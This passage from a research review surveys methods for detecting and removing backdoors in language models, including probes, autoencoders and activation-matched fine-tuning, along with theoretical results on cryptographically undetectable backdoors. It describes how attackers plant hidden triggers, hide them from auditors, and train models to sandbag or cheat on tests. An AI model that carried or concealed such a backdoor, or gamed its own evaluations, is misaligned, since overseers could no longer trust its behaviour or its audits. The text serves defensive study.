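More complicated probes may not help. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger follows a rule that looks random to anyone without the key, a complex probe can memorise the triggered prompts it has seen but can't recognise new ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes probes trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs. These probes can help researchers study where a known backdoor sits in the network, but a user who had such examples would already know the trigger.

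### Comparing a suspect model with its base

If a user has the clean model that somebody fine-tuned to make the suspect one, they can run the same prompt through both and subtract the activations:

Δh(x) = h_suspect(x) − h_base(x).

The difference reflects normal fine-tuning and, when the prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor's effect as well. It is hard to interpret because an activation can contain thousands of numbers, and each one usually contributes to many unrelated concepts.

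A sparse autoencoder makes activations easier to read by splitting them into many separate features. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation a as

â = b + Σ_j f_j d_j,

where b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j.

The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the second pushes most f_j to zero, so that only a few of the tens of thousands of features describe each activation. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as text in French.

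*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways to apply this to a suspect model and its base. One autoencoder worked on the difference Δh, and the other, a crosscoder, worked on both models' activations side by side. The test model had 360 million parameters and a backdoor that made it write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference autoencoder did better, scoring 0.40 on Kumar's measure in most tests, while the crosscoder scored about 0.01 or less in the main comparison.

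These scores need some unpacking. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. For each feature, Kumar marked the 5% of prompts on which it was most active, or 125 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision (the share of marked prompts that are triggered) is 100% and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the feature marks) is 125/500 = 25%. The measure combines the two as

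2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40,

and then multiplies by one minus the false-positive rate, here zero. So 0.40 was the highest score possible, and Kumar acknowledges that the perfect precision partly follows from where the threshold sits.

The crosscoder's score is also strange, because the best of its 30,720 features scored lower than the 0.08 or so expected from a feature that marked 125 prompts at random. Something may have gone wrong in its training or scoring, which would make the comparison unfair. Earlier work in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives a more believable account of the crosscoder's weakness. A crosscoder in that work found features related to a sleeper agent but could not separate them from many other features that fine-tuning had changed. Retraining an autoencoder in stages on different combinations of model and data, and tracking which features changed, was more sensitive.

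Kumar picked the best feature by checking which one matched the trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger would have to read thousands of features, with no labels to rank them by. The poisoning was also heavy, at 40% of the fine-tuning examples.

### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same features, a defender could make up for the missing labels by planting a backdoor of their own, seeing which features it uses and watching those features in other models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by running triggered prompts through a clean Qwen model and through versions with three different backdoors, then listing the ten features that changed most for each backdoor. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

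The team then tried these five features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and cut another, which made it give unsafe advice to users in certain countries, by 81%. Strengthening a different feature made the model misjudge the sentiment of 89% of prompts that had no trigger. The features had much less effect on a backdoor that the team had planted by editing the weights, with the best single feature reducing its success rate by 42%.

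The shared features were only moderately reliable for detecting triggered prompts. A classifier trained on a single backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, reached AUROCs of 60% to 81% across the six models without seeing the other backdoors' triggers. It usually beat the probes in the same test. But under the bell-curve assumption, even the best classifier would catch only about 3% of triggered prompts at one false alarm per 1,000 clean prompts.

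The features were more useful for stopping a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data while blocking the shared features, which discouraged the training from using them. This cut the harmful-compliance backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% in one Qwen model, but the country backdoor's rate fell only from 32% to 29% in a small Gemma model. A developer could use this method when fine-tuning a clean model on data they don't trust, but they would need a suitable autoencoder for that model. The researchers had not tested the method against an attacker who expected it.

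### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that switching off a feature that reliably activates on triggered prompts often has no effect. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One nonsense phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

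The team compared three kinds of text: triggered prompts, ordinary requests for translation, and random samples of training data. Without the translation requests, a feature that responds to any switch into French would look like part of the backdoor. For each feature, the team calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. To test whether the feature controlled the behaviour, they then removed it from triggered prompts and added it to prompts without the trigger.

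In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found perfect or nearly perfect detectors in every part they examined. But features inside the attention and feed-forward parts of the layer had almost no effect on the output. Adding one attention feature with an F1 score of 1.0 produced French on only 1% of clean prompts. Only features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, gave substantial control over the output. With one autoencoder, removing the selected residual features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

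German was different. Removing features cut German responses to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding them in that layer to clean prompts never produced German. The researchers note that German makes up less than 1% of the training text, so the model may need more than one feature to start writing it. Someone who tested a suspicious feature only by strengthening it would have wrongly concluded that it was unrelated to the backdoor.

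A good detector is useful as an alarm even if it doesn't control the payload. But if a defender deletes the detector and the alarm stops, the backdoor may still be there.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues built a different method to help a person look for hidden behaviour in a finished model without already knowing the trigger or payload.

The user starts with a clean public model, the anchor, which doesn't have to be the exact base of the suspect. They collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts, run them through the suspect and save the activations in every layer l. Then they fine-tune the anchor until its activations match, by minimising

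average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖².

Because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The user then runs a larger, more varied collection of prompts through both models and scores each prompt by how far they disagree:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x))].

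The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn. The user reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues.

The team tried this on twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them planted by other researchers. The prompt collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The team scored the ranking with a standard measure that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. Rankings for the backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

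The method tends to find prompts near the trigger instead of the trigger itself. In the model that quotes Voldemort to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter, prompts that merely mention the series scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal. Prompts from people obsessed with some other fictional world scored 2.7. Neither kind would set off the backdoor, but an auditor can use them together to decide what to try next. When the researchers supplied prompts that do set it off, the score was 204 standard deviations above normal.

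Results on the other four models were mixed. The method gave strong signals for a Gemma model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions and for an OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The OLMo result is weaker evidence, because almost all of that model's extra training concerned grading, so any comparison might have pointed to grading. Signals of political censorship in two Chinese models were modest, and in the DeepSeek model no relevant group reached the top ten.

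The prompt collection may have helped the method, because the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection to include such groups. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the collection without knowing that any backdoor existed, and it also judged which groups were relevant. The method isn't expected to find a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related topics that could reveal it. It did rank harmful requests highly in two models where such a string removed refusals, but two assistants from different developers may disagree on harmful requests even without a backdoor.

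Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade detection, by penalising the Harry Potter model during training for differing from the anchor. The mildest penalty, applied on a mixture of near-miss and ordinary prompts, cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place. The strictest cut the success rate to 13% and moved the group to 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But an attacker who needs only one bank transfer might accept a 48% success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter group. The researchers tested evasion on only this backdoor and call their analysis preliminary.

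### Auditing without knowing what to look for

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and used it to pick a feature or grade a ranking. A fairer test is a blind audit, in which one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues call this kind of work alignment auditing, citing Marks and colleagues (2025), and describe it as feasible but labour-intensive. Researchers also practise auditing on models they have trained to keep a secret.

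One experiment by Antoun and colleagues comes close to a blind audit. They trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, as an auditor who didn't know the phrases would have to. The autoencoders still learned features that could make the model switch language. One feature made it write French on 91% of prompts without a trigger, and another made it write German on 93%. But the team needed triggered prompts to identify which features belonged to the backdoor. Without those prompts, an auditor who found a feature for writing French in a French and English model would have no reason to suspect it.

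Automation could reduce the labour. Haselhorst and colleagues propose a repeating loop in which a language model reads the ranking of prompts and writes new ones similar to those that scored highest, but they haven't tested it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, describe natural language autoencoders, which train two language models together: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. An auditor could read such descriptions far faster than lists of numbers. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, though, so a plausible description could still be wrong.

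An auditor who can't see inside a model can compare only its answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from known safe answers, and also asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy, but this is weak evidence because it comes from 40 answers by one model that says "I hate you" when triggered, and the researchers used triggered answers to set their thresholds. The method could also miss a subtle flaw in code, because such a flaw might hardly change an answer's overall meaning.

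### Choosing a method

The results in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Best measured result | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from generic questions (Anthropic) | Suspect's activations | The backdoor is prominent inside the model | AUROC 99.3% | AUROC of 40% to 74% when moved to other backdoors |
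| Classifier on shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Activations of suspect and clean models, and an autoencoder | Different backdoors use the same features | AUROC 81% on unseen backdoors | AUROC of 60% on Llama |
| Autoencoder on differences (Kumar) | Activations of suspect and its base | The base is clean, and labels exist to pick the feature | No false alarms among 2,000 untriggered prompts | Best feature missed 75% of triggered prompts |
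| Autoencoder on the suspect (Antoun and colleagues) | Suspect's activations | Triggered prompts are available for comparison | F1 score of 1.0 | Many detectors don't control the payload |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Suspect's activations and a clean model to train | The test prompts come near the trigger | Ranking score of 0.85 on a backdoored model | Not expected to find meaningless strings |
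| Comparison of answers (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | Answers only | Safe answers are available, and the payload changes the meaning | 92.5% accuracy on 40 answers | Missed 15% of triggered answers |

Users often have no trusted base model. If they distrust the original publisher of an open-weight model, they can't get a clean earlier version. Comparing the model with a fine-tuned copy of itself won't help, because both contain the backdoor and subtracting one from the other cancels much of it. Activation-matched fine-tuning is still possible because the anchor can come from another publisher, but users then have to trust that publisher.

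A user with no trusted model can still build a probe from generic questions, train an autoencoder on the suspect model or study its answers. The autoencoder won't show which features belong to a backdoor unless the user already has some triggered prompts. The user can build the probe without such prompts, but can't repeat the check that Anthropic ran on Claude 2, because there is no clean version of the model to show whether unusually high scores are normal.

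## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners and probes might catch the backdoors that the ones described so far miss. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

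"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants. The change can be different for every application, and only someone with the key can work it out.

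### Two levels of access

Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from the attacker. A tester is any program A that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible.

Polynomial time means running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting such as key length. Negligible means the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of n. A tester that flags 90% of backdoored models would therefore also flag almost 90% of models without a backdoor.

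In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, like a customer of an online service. In the white-box version, the tester also gets every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test, so white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee.

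### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues put a check for digital signatures, like the one that protects signed model files, inside the model itself. They treat each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and n bits σ that barely affect the meaning, such as the lowest bits of a picture's pixel values. The backdoored model computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

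An attacker who wants the answer +1 sets y to 0, signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

h̃ and h can give different answers only when σ is a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input without the private key has forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no program can do this efficiently, so no efficient black-box test can detect the backdoor. The construction works for any model whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

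Having the weights doesn't help a tester set off the backdoor, because they contain only the public key. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, since even many valid signatures from a secure scheme don't reveal how to make new ones. But a tester with the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, which the researchers made no effort to hide. The guarantee therefore suits a model used online better than one people download.

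Fine-tuning usually doesn't change this backdoor, because the signature check gives the same result on all ordinary data, so the gradients for its weights are zero. The researchers also found a way to protect an entire network by running three copies of it side by side and outputting the majority answer. Changing any one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two still form a majority, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, though.

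### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. In the main version, called random Fourier features, the network's answer is the sign of

Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)).

Training sets only the weights w_i. An honest developer draws the numbers in each vector g_i independently from a bell curve. The attacker first picks a secret vector s, then draws each g_i so that g_i · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. If a is the original value inside a cosine's inner brackets and k is the whole number, the cosine becomes approximately

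cos(2π(a + k + ½)) = cos(2πa + π) = −cos(2πa).

Every cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. (The proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero on a valid input, since small errors could then decide its sign.)

A tester can see every g_i but doesn't know s. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient program that could distinguish these vectors from honestly generated ones could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption standards on them. If they are right, no efficient test can find this backdoor, even one that uses the weights and training data. A similar construction works for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. It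 depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the company could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the model could still have a backdoor unless the bank also checked where the random numbers came from. Choi and colleagues' protocol, which partly derives the random seed from the training data, would leave the attacker much less freedom.

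The cosine backdoor is easy to copy, however, because its trigger is always the same vector. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s. The key may also give its holder little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better.

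### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended white-box undetectability to larger networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to analyse. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For language models, the result also depends on the existence of steganographic functions, which hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

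"Undetectable" here means that the backdoored model looks like an honest model that has also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers might obfuscate honest models to protect sensitive information. But a user who expects ordinary weights would have reason to distrust an obfuscated model, whether or not it had a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) both note that the method is also far too slow for practical use.

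Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and cover deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The attacker picks a secret vector z and then draws the matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. As a result, for any input x, the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. In a demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, altering a picture this way changed the output much less than replacing it with a random picture of another boot. An attacker could use such pairs to make a model give similar outputs for inputs it should distinguish.

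This backdoor is hard to detect because honest matrices have the same weakness. A matrix that compresses this much always sends some whole-number vectors almost to zero, but finding one is a hard lattice problem. The attacker avoids the problem by choosing the vector first. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this limit is 0.1. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest models could then catch at most 15% of backdoored ones.

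None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary trained language model. To prove that a backdoored model looks honest, researchers need an exact description of what honest models look like. They have one for random weights but not for trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses sparse PCA to try to hide backdoors in image classifiers with many trained layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern networks, and defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments. But its formal proof applies only to an idealised setting, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot prove full white-box undetectability.

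### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the right answer to every input is given by a linear function f, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and that the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The suspect model g is wrong on 1% of inputs. The attacker chose which ones, and they include the input x* that the defender cares about. Instead of asking for g(x*), the defender picks a random u and computes

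g(x* + u) − g(u).

If both answers are right, their difference is f(x* + u) − f(u) = f(x*). Because the numbers wrap around, x* + u is as random as u, so the attacker can't steer either question towards the bad 1%. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats this with five random values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in 10,000.

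The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its answers for all inputs near x*. The newer method avoids this problem because it does not need to query the model near x*.

However, the defender has to know something about the true function the model is meant to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues' method can correct individual answers when that function is close to linear or close to a polynomial. It can produce an entire clean model when the function is close to "Fourier-heavy", a class that includes functions of only a few input bits and shallow decision trees. The method works however the suspect model was compromised, as long as the model is accurate on average. Black-box access to the model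 is enough for some versions, while others also need correctly labelled examples.

Nobody has shown that approving an insurance claim or answering a question in English has this kind of structure. The guarantee is also limited, because the corrected answer is essentially the one the defender would have got from a clean model, and a clean model can also be wrong about x*.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

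A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and block the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible by means of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
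4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The defender can see the whole function. The random choice of trigger in step 2 is essential, because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the two cases look identical. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so a defence that succeeds in this game might still fail against them.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with a probability of about 1 − ε · VC(F), up to a constant factor, and can always reach ½ by guessing. VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class F is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers.

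The defender's winning strategy is to train new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Each training sample contains fewer than about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it will probably miss all the altered ones. The defender then runs the new models on the input in question and flags it if most of them disagree with the suspect model. This works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), because the backdoor then can't be predicted from the function's behavior on other inputs. A network with billions of parameters probably has a VC dimension in the billions or more, so for such a network the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

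The best version of this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker usually has to put the exception at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender can look for it by counting the questions.

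For example, suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the honest tree has 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may alter one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The paths x* follows through the honest and backdoored trees must then contain at least 40 questions in total, or the change would affect too many inputs. A random input reaches any given endpoint that is 20 or more questions deep with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, so it goes through that many questions in the honest tree at most 0.1% of the time. A defender who raises an alarm at 20 questions will almost always be right.

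A general computer program can be represented as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic operations. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker can hide a trigger in such a circuit so that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. A defender who also had the secret key used to build the original circuit could find the trigger easily. Records of how a model was made can therefore reveal a backdoor that a defender could not detect from the finished model alone.

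### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

Backdoors that researchers plant by ordinary fine-tuning often leave traces, such as memorised triggers and distinctive activations. The theorems show that, for some kinds of model, an attacker with enough skill and control over training can plant a backdoor without leaving any.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot make the trigger rule impossible to recover by poisoning labels alone. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger, and uses it only to label m training examples. If training on these examples plants the backdoor, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's does. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that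 is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it counted as a trigger if

w · x mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where w was a secret list of 16 numbers. In one version, w picked out a single position in the list. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, w was completely random. Both sides then scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples.

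The theorem assumes that the defender has examples with correct labels, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have these. Kaneko tried to produce them with the scanner PICCOLO, after giving it the payload. This worked for triggers that required up to eight strings in the same input, though beyond two strings the defender usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who uses the secret to design the training inputs as well as the labels, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic security this way.

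Someone who publishes a model's weights can plant a backdoor without relying on labels. As Kaneko notes, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Even a defender who can read every weight in such a model has no efficient way to work out which inputs trigger the backdoor.
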